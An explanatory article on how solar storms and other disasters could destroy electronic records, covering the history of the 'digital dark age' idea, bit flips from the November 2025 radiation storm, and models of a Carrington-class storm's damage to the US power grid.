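# Digital dark ages: how solar storms and other catastrophes could destroy electronic knowledge, and how it can be preserved

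## What a digital dark age is and how a solar storm could cause one

A digital dark age is a period about which later people know little because its electronic records disappeared or became unreadable. The phrase borrows from the Dark Ages, an old name for the early medieval centuries in Europe, from which comparatively few written records survive. Most historians now avoid the old name, and the comparison is narrow. In *Are We Facing a "Digital Dark Age?"*, the preservation engineer David Rosenthal (2011) noted that medieval monks did well at carrying older books through the period. Later readers lack the period's own writing, partly because scribes made fewer copies of new chronicles than of the classics, and partly because people wrote less in such unsettled times. A society could be well informed and still enter a digital dark age, because the loss of its records affects what later people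 can know about it.

Paper can survive for a long time with little care. In Rosenthal's example, a box of it in a basement is good for a hundred years, and the reader needs only eyes and a knowledge of the language. Electronic files are much more vulnerable to neglect, and most new knowledge now exists only in that form. Files can become unreadable as technology changes over the decades, or a disaster can strike a great many of them at once. An extreme solar storm is an obvious candidate for such a disaster because it affects a large part of the planet within hours.

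### How the term arose

People worried about losing digital records before the phrase "digital dark age" existed. Jeff Rothenberg, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, described the problem without using the phrase in a January 1995 article in *Scientific American*. In the article, his descendants in 2045 find a CD that supposedly holds clues to his fortune. As Rosenthal retells it, the disc may have decayed, the heirs may find no drive that takes it, and they may find no software that can turn its bits into a document.

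In 1997 Terry Kuny, a consultant at the National Library of Canada, gave a workshop paper called "A Digital Dark Ages?" at the Copenhagen conference of the International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA). IFLA's *International Preservation News* reprinted it in May 1998. Kuny thought the dark ages had already begun. He wrote that technology became obsolete every 18 months or so, and that this threatened old files more than the decay of the tapes and discs that held them. He also argued that software companies make their money by selling upgrades, so they have little reason to keep a format unchanged long enough for an archive to rely on it. He told his audience that "no one understands how to archive digital documents" and that microfilm remained the medium of choice for large collections.

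The Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco non-profit that promotes thinking on a scale of 10,000 years, later claimed to have coined the term at a 1998 meeting. Kuny's title is older, but the meeting brought the idea to a circle of well-known technologists. The foundation and two institutes of the Getty Trust organised the meeting, which ran from 8 to 10 February at the Getty Center in Los Angeles. The Long Now Foundation's *Time and Bits* (1998) gives the ever faster obsolescence of hardware and software as the reason for holding it. Momméja (2024), in *Time, bits, and nickel*, describes an accompanying online forum where the futurist Jaron Lanier asked how long a digital document could remain intelligible in an archive. At the meeting, Brewster Kahle, founder of the Internet Archive, said that civilisation had made a "digital bet" on a medium without a memory. The supercomputer designer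 Danny Hillis suggested that future historians might find the present a blank, a Dark Age.

Stewart Brand, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, brought Hillis's remark to a wider audience. In *Written on the Wind*, published in *Civilization* magazine in November 1998, he observed that historians of science can read Galileo's technical letters from the 1590s but not those of the computer scientist Marvin Minsky from the 1960s. In *Escaping the Digital Dark Age*, Brand (1999) distinguished storage, which is easy, from preservation, which means keeping information catalogued, accessible and usable on current equipment. Preservation takes constant work and money, and Brand saw no business case for it.

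All these writers feared slow loss through obsolescence. Whether they were right is disputed. Rosenthal argued in 2011 that no format in wide use in 1995 had since gone obsolete, and Ian Milligan's history *Averting the Digital Dark Age* (2024) recounts how librarians and the Internet Archive built a lasting record of the web. Rosenthal was optimistic because files are now kept online, in data centres "using as much power as an aluminum smelter", where their keepers routinely copy them to new disks every few years. This copying is a good defence against obsolescence, but it depends on a constant supply of electricity and working machines. A sudden disaster could take those away from an archive even if all its formats were up to date.

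### What a file needs in order to be read

Kuny held that a digital object can last for as long as hardware, software and people stay together, a relationship he called the "preservation nexus". Brand added catalogues and encryption. If one also counts electricity, which these authors mostly took for granted, the full list has seven entries:

- Intact bits. The ones and zeros must survive in some physical form, such as magnetised spots on a disk or pits in a CD, with few enough errors for software to repair.
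- A working reader, meaning a drive that fits the medium and a computer that fits the drive. A book displays itself, as the archivist Howard Besser remarked, but nobody can see what is on a CD-ROM without a machine.
- A known format. The same eight bits can stand for a letter, a shade of grey or part of an instruction, and only the rules of the format settle which.
- A catalogue that records what each file is and where it sits. Without one, a single document among billions is hard to tell from a document that no longer exists.
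- Any decryption keys. A patient programmer can often work out a forgotten format. Good encryption exists to defeat exactly that kind of patience.
- Power, for the reader and, in a data centre, for the cooling and network equipment as well.
- People who know how to use all of this, and usually an organisation that pays them.

A file is readable only while everything it depends on still works. Obsolescence affects reading devices and file formats over years, so an attentive archivist has time to copy the files elsewhere. A solar storm threatens power and communications first, possibly within hours. Any harm to the stored bits or to the supply of skilled people would follow less directly, and file formats would be unaffected.

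### What the Sun sends out

The Sun consists of plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have separated into electrons and charged nuclei. Plasma conducts electricity and carries magnetic fields along as it moves. Above sunspots, these fields twist and store energy, which they release when they suddenly shift into a simpler arrangement. People call almost any result of these energy releases a "solar storm", although the results differ in important ways.

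A solar flare is a flash of light, including X-rays and extreme ultraviolet. It reaches the Earth in about eight minutes and affects only the side that faces the Sun. When the upper atmosphere absorbs the X-rays, radio signals passing through it can fade.

A radiation storm is a burst of high-energy particles, mostly protons. The flare accelerates some of them, and the shock wave ahead of a fast plasma cloud accelerates others. The fastest arrive within tens of minutes, and the flow can last for days. The Earth's magnetic field steers many of them towards the poles, and the atmosphere stops nearly all the rest.

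A coronal mass ejection (CME) is a cloud of billions of tonnes of plasma that carries its own magnetic field. Most CMEs miss the Earth, and those that hit take between most of a day and several days to arrive. One eruption can produce a flare, a radiation storm and a CME, so the three often occur close together in time. But many flares occur without a CME, and a CME that misses the Earth can still send fast particles towards it.

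If a CME reaches Earth, the direction of its magnetic field matters about as much as its speed. A field that points south, opposite to the Earth's field at the boundary between them, links up with it and lets energy into the space around the planet, whereas if the field points north, much of the cloud flows past. The captured energy drives huge electric currents, some of them only about 100 kilometres overhead, where the aurora glows. As these currents change, they disturb the magnetic field at the ground, and this disturbance is called a geomagnetic storm. Extreme storms are usually compared with the one of September 1859, which is named after the astronomer Richard Carrington.

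A changing magnetic field creates an electric field. This is the principle of the bicycle dynamo, and Faraday's law states it for any closed loop:

V = −dΦ/dt

Here V is the voltage around the loop and Φ is the magnetic flux through it, roughly the field strength multiplied by the loop's area. What counts is the rate of change. A steady field drives no current through a stationary loop, however strong it is. In a power grid the loop runs along a transmission line, down into the ground through the earthed transformer at one end, back through the rock and up again at the other end. The current that flows around it is a geomagnetically induced current (GIC). Engineers usually work with the electric field E along the ground, in volts per kilometre, so that a line of length L and total resistance R carries a current of about

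I = E × L / R

In a hypothetical case, a field of 1 volt per kilometre produces 200 volts along a 200-kilometre line, and if the whole loop has a resistance of 4 ohms, 50 amperes flow. The same field produces a ten-thousandth of a volt along a ten-centimetre disk drive. GICs are therefore a problem for power lines, pipelines and other long grounded conductors, but not for a laptop. The electric field at the surface tends to be stronger where the rock beneath conducts poorly. Because GICs change slowly, over seconds or minutes, they affect the grid almost as direct current would, and equipment built for alternating current at 50 or 60 cycles a second handles direct current badly.

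### Four routes from a storm to an archive

The storm's magnetic field could act directly on the storage medium. Hard disks and tapes hold each bit as a tiny region magnetised in a particular direction, and every magnetic material has a coercivity, the strength of outside field needed to reverse its magnetisation. To wipe a disk directly, the storm's field at the ground would have to come near the coercivity of the disk's magnetic material. Film, glass, paper and flash memory chips do not hold information magnetically, so the field could not erase them this way.

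Particles from a solar radiation storm could flip bits in computer memory. When a fast proton hits an atom high in the atmosphere, the collision throws out other particles, including neutrons, a few of which reach the ground. If a neutron strikes a silicon nucleus inside a chip, the fragments leave a trail of electric charge, and enough charge in one memory cell turns a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Engineers call this a soft error because it doesn't damage the chip, and the cell works normally the next time the computer writes to it. The error could still corrupt an archive if the computer copies the wrong bit to permanent storage before a check catches it. Cosmic rays from outside the solar system cause the same errors every day, so many computers already use error-correcting codes, which are extra bits that let the machine locate and reverse small mistakes.

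GICs can cause data loss by knocking out the power grid. Disks and tapes keep their contents without electricity, but working memory does not, so any unsaved changes are lost. A long blackout also halts maintenance, and digital archives need a lot of it. Momméja quotes figures from the Internet Archive, whose staff replaced 2,453 drives in 2015, or nearly seven a day. Drives wear more slowly when they are not spinning, but nobody can check them or rebuild a bad copy from a good one until the power returns.

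A storm could also break network links by disturbing satellites or cutting power to cables and exchanges. Readers then could not reach the files, and archives in different cities could not compare their copies. An archive that keeps its catalogue or decryption keys on a distant server could be unable to open any of its files, even if its own power and disks were working.

### Outage and permanent loss

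An outage is a temporary loss of access to data that still exist, however long it lasts and however many people it affects. Data are permanently lost when no readable copy survives. If a whole continent went without computers for a month but its disks came through intact, that would be a terrible outage, not a permanent loss. In 2019, by contrast, the social network MySpace lost millions of songs, videos and photos while moving its data, without any disaster. Any song that had no copy elsewhere was permanently lost.

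The word "readable" matters in the definition because data can survive without anyone being able to read it. Kuny wrote of objects in "digital limbo", stuck in an obsolete format or on a medium that no available machine can read. Somebody may later build a reader for them, so it is sometimes clear only in hindsight whether a loss was permanent. Recovery is less likely when the owner of a strongly encrypted file has lost the key, and the contents are then effectively lost even if every bit survives.

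Outages can also turn into permanent loss, as when the last good drive fails before anyone replaces it, or a company goes bankrupt and the only decryption keys are lost. Extra copies protect against this if they do not all fail together. Copies that depend on the same power grid or the same faulty software are vulnerable to common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw destroys or disables several at once. Keeping a second copy in another city is an ordinary precaution against fire or flood, but a geomagnetic storm can disturb power grids across a continent, so another city may not be far enough away.

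To cause a digital dark age, a solar storm would have to do more than switch machines off. It would have to destroy the data in most copies directly, or keep power, spare parts and skilled staff away for so long that the copies decayed before anyone could restart the machines.

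## The November 2025 radiation storm and direct damage to stored data

People often claim that extreme solar storms would wipe hard disks and tapes, as a strong magnet does. Only a storm's magnetic field or its particles could do this directly, and physicists have measured both well enough to check the claim.

### The magnetic field is far too weak

During the solar storm of September 1859, the magnetometer at the Colaba Observatory in Bombay recorded a fall of about 1,600 nanotesla in the horizontal part of the Earth's magnetic field. This is the usual benchmark for the storm, although the disturbance may have been larger elsewhere. At Kew and Greenwich, the traces ran off the photographic paper.

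Makers of modern hard disks use alloys with a coercivity of around 5,000 oersteds, which corresponds to an outside field of about 0.5 tesla. The ratio is then

0.5 T / 0.0000016 T ≈ 300,000

Erasing modern data tape takes roughly half as strong a field as erasing a hard disk, or about 150,000 times the Colaba figure. An old audio cassette is much easier to erase, at around 0.03 tesla, but that is still nearly 20,000 times the Colaba figure. If the true peak in 1859 was ten times that figure, erasing a hard disk would still take a field 30,000 times as strong as the storm's.

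The Earth's steady magnetic field, at around 50 microtesla, is much stronger than the change at Colaba. Turning a laptop around on a desk changes the field along its disk by more than the 1859 storm would have.

Induced currents, a danger to long power lines, are negligible in a small device. Suppose that the field changes by 5 microtesla in a minute, which would be very fast, and that a circuit inside a computer forms a loop ten centimetres square. By Faraday's law the voltage is

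(0.000005 T / 60 s) × 0.01 m² ≈ 0.0000000008 V

That is less than a billionth of a volt, while the computer's chips work at about one volt. Problems on the power grid can still affect a computer plugged into the mains, but not a disk on a shelf.

### What instruments measured on 11 November 2025

On 11 November 2025, an X5 flare, in the strongest class, accompanied a burst of protons so energetic that their effects reached the ground. Physicists call this a ground-level enhancement (GLE), and this was the 77th recorded since 1942. Mishev, Heber and colleagues (2026), in *Ground level enhancement GLE #77 on 11 November 2025*, rank it as the strongest since September 1989 and the fourth strongest since neutron monitors came into use, judged by the total increase over the whole event.

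British and Dutch researchers launched weather balloons to measure the November 2025 radiation storm. The balloons carried a small radiation monitor called SAIRA, which Clewer, Morris and colleagues (2026) describe in *Development and Deployment of the Smart Active Ionising Radiation at Altitude (SAIRA)*. Dyer, Ryden and colleagues at the Surrey Space Centre list two balloon flights from Lerwick in Shetland, one from Camborne in Cornwall and one in the Netherlands in their slides, *Space weather radiation impacts and mitigation for aircraft*. They also had readings from two airliners between London and New York and from neutron monitors at four British sites.

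The team published its results in *Space Weather* in October 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *Last Year's Monster Solar Storm Gave a Transatlantic Flight a 43% Radiation Boost* that the instruments reached a height of about 32 kilometres and that one London to New York flight received 42.6% more radiation than usual. Fuller and Klein (2026), at the Paris Observatory, had first estimated an increase of about 80% for a transatlantic flight.

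The increase in radiation at a particular height and moment could be far larger than the average increase over a flight. The University of Surrey's *Extreme space weather could disrupt flights and expose passengers to high radiation* put radiation at high altitudes at nearly ten times normal flight conditions. Vitetta (2026), *Tempesta solare dell'11 novembre 2025, la scoperta*, gives a headline figure of 40 times normal. These figures need not conflict, since the dose varied so much with height, place and time. The Lerwick balloon, for example, reached 40,000 feet at about noon, when the storm had already fallen to a quarter of its peak. Dyer and colleagues inferred from its reading that radiation above Lerwick had peaked at about 80 microsieverts an hour. The International Civil Aviation Organization classes that level as severe, but its warning centres issued no radiation alert.

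Sieverts measure the likely harm to living tissue. For a computer on the ground, the count of a neutron monitor is a better guide, because most soft errors there come from neutrons. Mishev and colleagues give each station's peak increase over the normal cosmic-ray count, and also the increase added up over the event. Converting that total into hours of normal cosmic rays makes it easier to picture:

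| Station | Peak increase | Extra particles, as time at the normal rate |
|---|---|---|
| South Pole (2,820 m) | 117% | 5.9 hours |
| Mawson, Antarctica | 125% | 2.8 hours |
| Oulu, Finland | 65% | 1.6 hours |
| Newark, Delaware | 61% | 1.2 hours |
| Moscow | 19% | 55 minutes |
| Rome | 2% | about 1 minute |

A server in Oulu therefore received about as much radiation in one day as it normally would in 25 and a half hours. Readings differed between stations partly because of latitude, but also because the first burst, which lasted about 40 minutes, came in a narrow beam. The monitor at Newark detected this burst, while the one at Thule in Greenland, much nearer the pole, detected only the slower phase that followed.

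The event also shows that the usual storm ratings are poor predictors of radiation at the ground. GLE 77 reached only S2 on the five-step American scale for radiation storms, which is based on protons of fairly low energy in space. A storm in January 2026 reached S4 but had almost no effect lower down, because the atmosphere stopped its particles. Dyer and colleagues report that the neutron count rose just 4% during an extreme geomagnetic storm in May 2024. A Carrington-class storm could therefore severely disturb power grids without bringing many neutrons to the ground.

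### How a neutron flips a bit, and what catches the error

A neutron has no electric charge, so it passes easily through a roof or a computer case and usually through the chip as well. In rare cases it hits a nucleus in the chip, and the fragments free one electron for about every 3.6 electronvolts of energy they lose in the silicon, or nearly 280,000 electrons per million electronvolts. A modern memory cell may change state after collecting only several thousand electrons, so a single hit can flip a cell, and it may flip more than one if the fragments cross neighbouring cells.

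Long before 2025, ordinary cosmic rays were enough to cause faults in aircraft computers. Dyer and colleagues recall an autopilot that developed a fault about every 200 flight hours, at a rate that varied with altitude and latitude. Its designers had to change it.

Most servers now use error-correcting memory. A common design adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data. Each check bit records whether a certain selection of the data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The selections overlap so that every possible single flip disturbs a different combination of checks, which lets the machine identify the wrong bit and flip it back. If two bits in the same group of 72 flip, the machine can detect the error but not repair it, and it will often halt the program. To make this rarer, designers assign neighbouring cells to different groups, and many servers regularly read through their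 memory to repair single errors before a second occurs in the same group. Most cheaper laptops and desktops lack this protection.

A checksum is a short number that a program computes from the whole contents of a file. The program stores the number and later computes it again to check whether the file has changed. With a good 256-bit checksum, an accidental change has practically no chance of producing the same number. A checksum does not repair the file, so the archive also needs a second copy to restore from. It also can't reveal a bit that flipped before the program first computed it, because the stored number will match the damaged file.

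### The Airbus recall

On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 operating JetBlue flight 1230 suddenly lost height because of corrupted data in an aircraft computer, although the Sun's role is doubtful. Airbus then warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on (Sankaran, 2025). On 28 November, the European aviation safety agency issued an emergency directive for the A320 family. According to Lee, roughly 6,000 jets were recalled for a software fix.

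But there was no solar storm on 30 October. GLE 77 came twelve days later, and the European Space Agency's *When the Sun disrupts aviation* says the agency knew of no major effect on aviation from it. Lee attributes the fault to a cosmic ray from outside the solar system, and Dyer and colleagues also think this is probable. This explanation is hard to prove because investigators find nothing wrong with the chip afterwards.

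Some people also doubt that a cosmic ray caused the JetBlue incident. Kevin Sullivan was the captain of Qantas flight 72, an Airbus that twice dropped several hundred feet in 2008. According to the Surrey slides, he sees a similarity between the two incidents and suspects that Airbus has put up a smokescreen. The slides also list as open questions who is investigating the JetBlue incident and where the findings will appear. A cosmic ray seems the most likely explanation of the published facts, but solar activity explains them poorly.

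The directive traced the weakness to a software update. Particles had been striking the same computers for years, but the update apparently made one of them less able to handle a wrong value, and new software fixed the problem for most of the fleet. This is relevant to archives because the harm from a flipped bit there also depends heavily on whether the software checks its data before acting on it.

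### Scaling up to AD 774

GLE 77 was small compared with the worst known events. Hands (2026) estimates that it was only about 2% as intense as the event of 23 February 1956, the largest ever measured directly. The gap in total radiation is narrower because the 2025 storm lasted so long. Its total was about a tenth of the 1956 total, by the figures of Mishev and colleagues.

For an event like the one in 1956, Dyer and colleagues calculate 4,176 flipped bits per gigabyte of memory per hour at flight altitude and 2.7 on the ground. They expect an event of that size every 50 to 70 years. Two per cent of the ground figure, or about 0.05, is a rough estimate for the peak of GLE 77. At that rate, a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory would have picked up about one extra flip in an hour, but the peak lasted less than an hour.

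Tree rings contain evidence of a much larger event. In 2012 the Japanese physicist Fusa Miyake and colleagues found a sudden jump in carbon-14 in cedar rings from AD 774 and 775. Neutrons make carbon-14 when they strike nitrogen in the air, so the jump implies an enormous burst of particles. Ice cores from both polar regions contain other radioactive atoms from the same time, and most researchers now think the Sun caused the burst. They estimate that the event was tens of times as large as the one in 1956. Tree rings show roughly half a dozen comparable events in the last 15,000 years.

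Taking 50 as a round multiple, the rate on the ground becomes

50 × 2.7 = 135 flips per gigabyte per hour

This figure can only be rough. A tree ring gives the total for a growing season, so nobody knows whether the particles came in one burst or several, or how high the peak was. Memory chips also differ widely in sensitivity.

At that rate, a large server with 512 gigabytes of memory would have about 69,000 bit flips an hour. Error correction would repair nearly all of them. If the hits fall at random and the server checks and repairs its memory once an hour, the chance that two land in the same 64-bit group in that time is about 4%. In a data centre with 10,000 such servers, a few hundred might halt every hour, and hits on less well protected parts of the processors would halt more. This would be a serious outage, but the machines could restart and their disks would still hold the files.

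A desktop computer with 16 gigabytes of memory and no error correction would have over 2,000 bit flips an hour. Many would occur in unused memory. Others would crash programs, and a few could end up in saved files.

Hayakawa and Poluianov (2026) warn that intense GLEs may also affect nuclear power and autonomous vehicles, where a wrong value can do harm before anyone can restart the machine. Hands stresses that such events come with essentially no warning, so operators have to test and protect their electronics in advance.

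### Which kinds of storage could lose data for good

Hard disks and tapes are safe from both the storm's particles and its field. Each bit is stored in the shared magnetic alignment of a great many atoms, which a brief trail of loose charge does not reverse. Film, glass, paper and optical discs store data as visible or physical marks that would stay legible even after exposure to the neutrons from the AD 774 event.

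Flash memory, used in phones and solid-state drives, is somewhat more exposed because it stores bits as trapped electric charge, and a particle can let some of the charge escape. But in a worn drive as many as one bit in a thousand may already read wrongly, and the drive's own error correction repairs these errors. If flash were as sensitive as working memory and the estimated rate for AD 774 continued for ten hours, about one bit in six million would flip, adding very little to the errors the drive already repairs.

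Particles can also destroy a chip, for instance by triggering a short circuit inside it. ESA knows of such failures on satellites but of none in aviation, where the radiation is far stronger than on the ground. If the control electronics of a few drives failed, the magnetic platters would remain intact, and a specialist could usually recover the data.

That leaves data that exist only in working memory, and new files that a computer writes incorrectly before anyone has copied them. A flipped bit may cause only a small blemish in a photograph, but in the only copy of an encryption key it can make everything the key protects unreadable. These losses would be permanent, but they would be scattered among individual files and mostly affect recent work on unprotected machines. An archive with several older copies could find any damage by comparing checksums and repair it, if it had electricity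 to run its computers.

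## A Carrington-class storm and the US power grid

A solar storm can do little direct damage to stored files, so the main danger to an archive is a long blackout. A day without power would be a nuisance, but the archive could run out of fuel, spare parts and money if the blackout lasted a year. Engineers largely agree on how a storm disturbs a power grid, but their estimates of how many people would lose power differ about tenfold, and their estimates of how long the blackout would last differ by much more.

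### The storms of 1859 and 1989

On 1 September 1859 Richard Carrington saw a brilliant flare while observing sunspots. A CME reached the Earth 17.6 hours later, one of the fastest crossings on record, according to *Solar storm risk to the North American electric grid* (2013) from the London insurance market Lloyd's. People saw the aurora almost as far south as Panama. Currents in telegraph wires, the longest electrical conductors of the time, gave operators shocks and started fires at many stations. The US Geological Survey's *The Solar Cycle, Geology, and Geoelectric Hazards for Power Grids* (2024) reports that a storm in May 1921 also set fire to telegraph stations in New York. No power grid existed in 1859, so nobody knows from experience what such a storm would do to one.

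The best evidence comes from a weaker storm in March 1989, when two CMEs reached the Earth about six hours apart. *Example of Space Weather effects on Power Grids* (Boteler, 2022) traces the blackout in Quebec to the second CME, which came with a flare below the strongest class. That CME arrived at 2:43 a.m. Quebec time, and the province lost power about two minutes later.

Quebec's utility, Hydro-Québec, brings much of its electricity south from dams near James Bay, along lines roughly 1,000 kilometres long. These lines relied on static compensators, devices that hold the voltage steady. All seven compensators on the James Bay route shut down within a minute, and then five lines disconnected. In a statement two days later, reprinted in *Power Failure in Canada During 1989* by Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, the utility put the immediate loss at 9,450 megawatts, or 44% of demand at the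 time. The rest of the system collapsed within seconds, and more than six million people lost power. Restoration took over nine hours, and 17% of customers still had no electricity at noon.

Quebec was especially vulnerable because of its long lines and its geology. The province sits on a huge shield of poorly conducting rock, so currents flow more easily through the power lines, as Hydro-Québec explains in *In March 1989, Québec experienced a blackout caused by a solar storm*.

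Later in the same storm, currents overheated a transformer at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey so badly that the plant's owner had to remove it, though the surrounding grid kept running. Quebec had lost its whole grid but kept most of its equipment, so it recovered within a day. How long a blackout lasted after a much larger storm would depend mainly on how many transformers were damaged like the one at Salem.

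### How a small direct current disables a transformer

A transformer changes the voltage of alternating current. It has two or more coils of wire, called windings, around a shared iron core. Current in one winding magnetises the core in one direction and then the other, 60 times a second in North America, and the changing magnetic flux produces a voltage in the other winding. Iron can carry only a limited amount of flux before it saturates, after which extra current adds very little. Because iron is heavy and expensive, designers make the core small enough that it comes close to saturation at the peak of every normal cycle.

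GICs enter a transformer through its connection to the ground. Because they act almost as direct current, they push the flux in a single direction. The flux in the core is then roughly

Φ(t) = Φ₀ + Φₘ sin(2πft)

where Φₘ is the normal peak, f is the frequency of the grid and Φ₀ is the offset from the GIC. In one half of each cycle the two terms add up and the core saturates. In the other half they partly cancel, and the core works normally. Engineers call this half-cycle saturation. It has three harmful effects.

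Heat is one of them. A saturated core cannot contain all the flux, so some leaks into the windings, the steel tank and the metal plates that hold the core together. The leaking flux drives currents in these parts and heats them. Rivers, Gajewski and Denkenberger (2024), in *Global transformer overheating from geomagnetic storms*, use a standard formula for the temperature of the hottest part:

T(t) = T_oil + ΔT × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

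T_oil is the temperature of the surrounding oil, which they set at 90 °C. ΔT is the rise that a given GIC would eventually cause, and τ is the time the part takes to complete about 63% of that rise. Suppose ΔT is 120 °C and τ is ten minutes. The part reaches 137 °C after five minutes and 204 °C after half an hour. Rivers and his co-authors set the limit at 180 °C for a transformer less than 25 years old and 140 °C for one over 40 years old, and they estimate that 39% of transformers are in the older group. In this example, even an old transformer would stay within its limit during a five-minute spike, but half an hour at the same current would heat even a new one past its limit.

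Saturation also lowers the grid's voltage. A saturated transformer draws a large pulse of magnetising current once per cycle. This increases the demand for reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and magnetic equipment without doing useful work. If too little reactive power is supplied near where it is used, the voltage there drops. A storm can saturate hundreds of transformers within minutes, and they all need more reactive power at once.

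The pulses also distort the alternating current by adding harmonics, which are currents at multiples of the normal frequency. Harmonics can trigger protective relays, the automatic switches that disconnect faulty equipment, even when there is no fault. In Quebec, the relays disconnected the compensators that were supplying reactive power. The voltage then swung out of control, lines tripped, and the remaining lines could not carry the load.

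A grid collapse can protect transformers. Geomagnetically induced currents (GICs) still flow through a transformer after the grid shuts down, but without the alternating flux, the core doesn't undergo half-cycle saturation and the transformer heats up little. The worst case for transformers is a grid that stays up for hours under a strong GIC.

### How often a storm of this size occurs

Nobody has measured a Carrington-class storm with modern instruments on the ground, so estimates of how often one occurs rely on smaller storms or old reports of auroras. Lloyd's used the aurora reports. Between 817 and 1570, writers in Yemen, Iraq, Egypt, Syria and Morocco recorded 20 credible auroras, and Lloyd's counted five as signs of a Carrington-level storm, or one every 151 years. East Asian records from 1137 to 1648 contain two such storms, about one every 250 years. Clouds must have hidden some auroras,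 and some manuscripts were lost, so the true interval could be shorter. Lloyd's settled on a return period of 150 years, with a range of 100 to 250.

*Space Weather*, part of the US government's Strategic National Risk Assessment, also cites a return period of about 150 years, with a range of 70 to 600. Published estimates of the chance of a Carrington-class storm in any decade range from 1.6% to 12%, which correspond to return periods of about 620 and 78 years.

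For a 100-year storm, the chance of at least one in ten years is

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

or about 10%. For a 250-year storm it is about 4%. These chances build up over the life of an archive: a collection meant to last a century has a 63% chance of meeting at least one 100-year storm. Storms like that of March 1989 are more common. Love, Bedrosian and colleagues (2026), in *Magnetic storms and geoelectric hazards*, expect one about every four solar cycles, or roughly every 44 years, which gives a chance of about one in five per decade.

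### A model that runs from the ground to the economy

Older studies of storm damage usually covered either the physics or the economics. *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling* (Oughton, Bor and colleagues, 2024) combined both in one model of the United States. *AGU Advances* published the final version in 2026, and the American Geophysical Union's magazine *Eos* summarised the results that September.

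The model starts with magnetic measurements from storms between 1985 and 2024. The team used surveys of the rock beneath the country to convert changes in the magnetic field into electric fields along the ground. For each site, they fitted a statistical curve to the highest values and extended it to storms that occur once in 100 or 250 years. The 250-year estimates go far beyond the 39 years of data, and a few strong storms in the record can shift them considerably.

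The team then built a simulated grid of 10,464 substations and 16,256 lines from public maps, leaving out lines below 161 kilovolts because they carry little GIC. They added up the electric field along each line to get a voltage, then used ordinary circuit equations to calculate the current into each transformer. Because utilities keep the details of their transformers secret, partly for security reasons, the team ran the calculation thousands of times with different plausible transformer types, ages and ground connections.

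Whether a transformer fails depends on the effective current I in each of its three phases. The model gives the probability as

P = N[ln(I / 75) / β]

Here N is the cumulative normal distribution and 75 amperes is the current at which half of the transformers fail. The spread β lies between 0.25 and 0.5. With β at 0.4, the chance of failure is about 16% at 50 amperes and 76% at 100 amperes. Age can lower the 75-ampere threshold by up to 40%, which would give a badly aged transformer a 60% chance of failing at 50 amperes.

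Each failed substation cuts off everyone who lives closer to it than to any other. An economic model adds up the lost business, including losses among suppliers elsewhere. According to Eos, a 100-year storm would leave 3.5 million people and 91,000 businesses without power, at a cost of $1.22 billion a day. A 250-year storm would affect up to 5 million people (about 1.5% of the US population) and more than 135,000 businesses. It would cost $1.81 billion a day, including about $980 million in direct losses.

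### What the model leaves out

Oughton and colleagues regard their estimates as a lower bound because their model counts only failures linked to heating in individual transformers. It omits the process that blacked out Quebec, because it doesn't include voltage collapse or cascades, in which one failure overloads the next part of the grid. It also doesn't include restoration time, so the team reports losses per day instead of a total. They note only that replacing transformers can take anywhere from days to over a year.

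Some of the model's assumptions, however, make the blackout larger. It assumes that every site reaches its peak field at the same moment. *Summary of space weather worst-case environments*, by a British expert group (Hapgood, Horne and Angling, 2026), cites growing evidence that the most intense bursts cover a few hundred kilometres at most. The 75-ampere threshold is also debatable. US reliability rules require a utility to study a transformer's heating at that current, but many transformers could carry it for a while without harm. Finally, real grids can often feed a town from a second substation, which the model does not allow.

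It also treats a burnt-out transformer and a wrongly tripped relay as the same kind of failure. A crew may be able to reset the relay in an hour, but replacing the transformer may take a year. So the 3.5 million people who lose power in the 100-year storm could include many who would have it back the same day.

The storm of May 2024 provided a partial test of the model. Oughton's team compared the currents it calculated with measurements by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public utility. The correlation was 0.70 at the best site and 0.02 at the worst. At some sites, the average current would have been a more accurate prediction than the model's. The model did better for slow changes in current, which matter most for heating. The team ranks this storm between the 50-year and 100-year levels, but it caused no widespread blackout in the US.

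### Why Lloyd's expected a much larger blackout

Lloyd's estimated in 2013 that a Carrington-level storm would put 20 to 40 million Americans at risk of an extended blackout lasting 16 days to two years, with a total cost of $0.6 trillion to $2.6 trillion. The storm's assumed return period of 150 years falls between the two return periods in Oughton's model, so a rarer storm does not explain the gap between the estimates. Cascading failure does not explain it either, because Lloyd's also left out voltage collapse.

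Much of the gap probably comes from how each study estimated the number of people who would lose power when transformers failed. Lloyd's considered only the largest transformers, rated at 345 kilovolts or more, and judged a whole county likely to lose power if most of those serving it failed, so a few failures near a big city could cut off millions of people. In Oughton's model, an average substation serves only about 32,000 people, and its failure does not affect neighbouring substations.

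The two studies also disagree about where the damage would fall. Lloyd's found the highest risk in the densely populated area between Washington and New York. Oughton and colleagues found it in Wisconsin, Minnesota and the rest of the Upper Midwest, as well as along the north-eastern coast. They calculated electric fields from ground surveys, many of which were not available in 2013, while Lloyd's relied on more general models of the rock. The newer study has better data on this point, although the 1989 storm caused most of its US grid problems in the East.

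Outages could last this long because damaged transformers take time to replace. Lloyd's assumed that moving and installing a spare takes a few weeks to several months. It put the wait for a new one at 5 to 12 months from an American factory and 6 to 16 months from abroad. The two-year figure therefore applies to places that lose many transformers and have no spares.

Lloyd's put the cost of the 1989 blackout at 13.2 billion Canadian dollars, whereas Oughton and colleagues give 13.2 million US dollars for the repairs. Since the digits are identical, Lloyd's probably wrote "billion" for "million". Its estimate for a future storm does not depend on this number. For that, it used the average cost of ordinary power cuts and assumed that the cost grows in proportion to time. That assumption is doubtful for a blackout of many months, during which some businesses would move and others would close.

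The electricity industry has often expected a shorter blackout. In the scenario that SNRA takes from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets the industry's reliability standards, the grid collapses without lasting damage to transformers and operators restart it within days. The usual comparison is the blackout of August 2003, which was not caused by the Sun. It cut off about 50 million people, most of them for around a day. Because the forecasts differ so much, SNRA simply assumes an average outage of one month for its high estimate.

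The two forecasts are compatible. A severe storm could black out a large region within minutes. Most customers could have power again after a few days, while a much smaller number, in areas with burnt-out transformers, could wait months.

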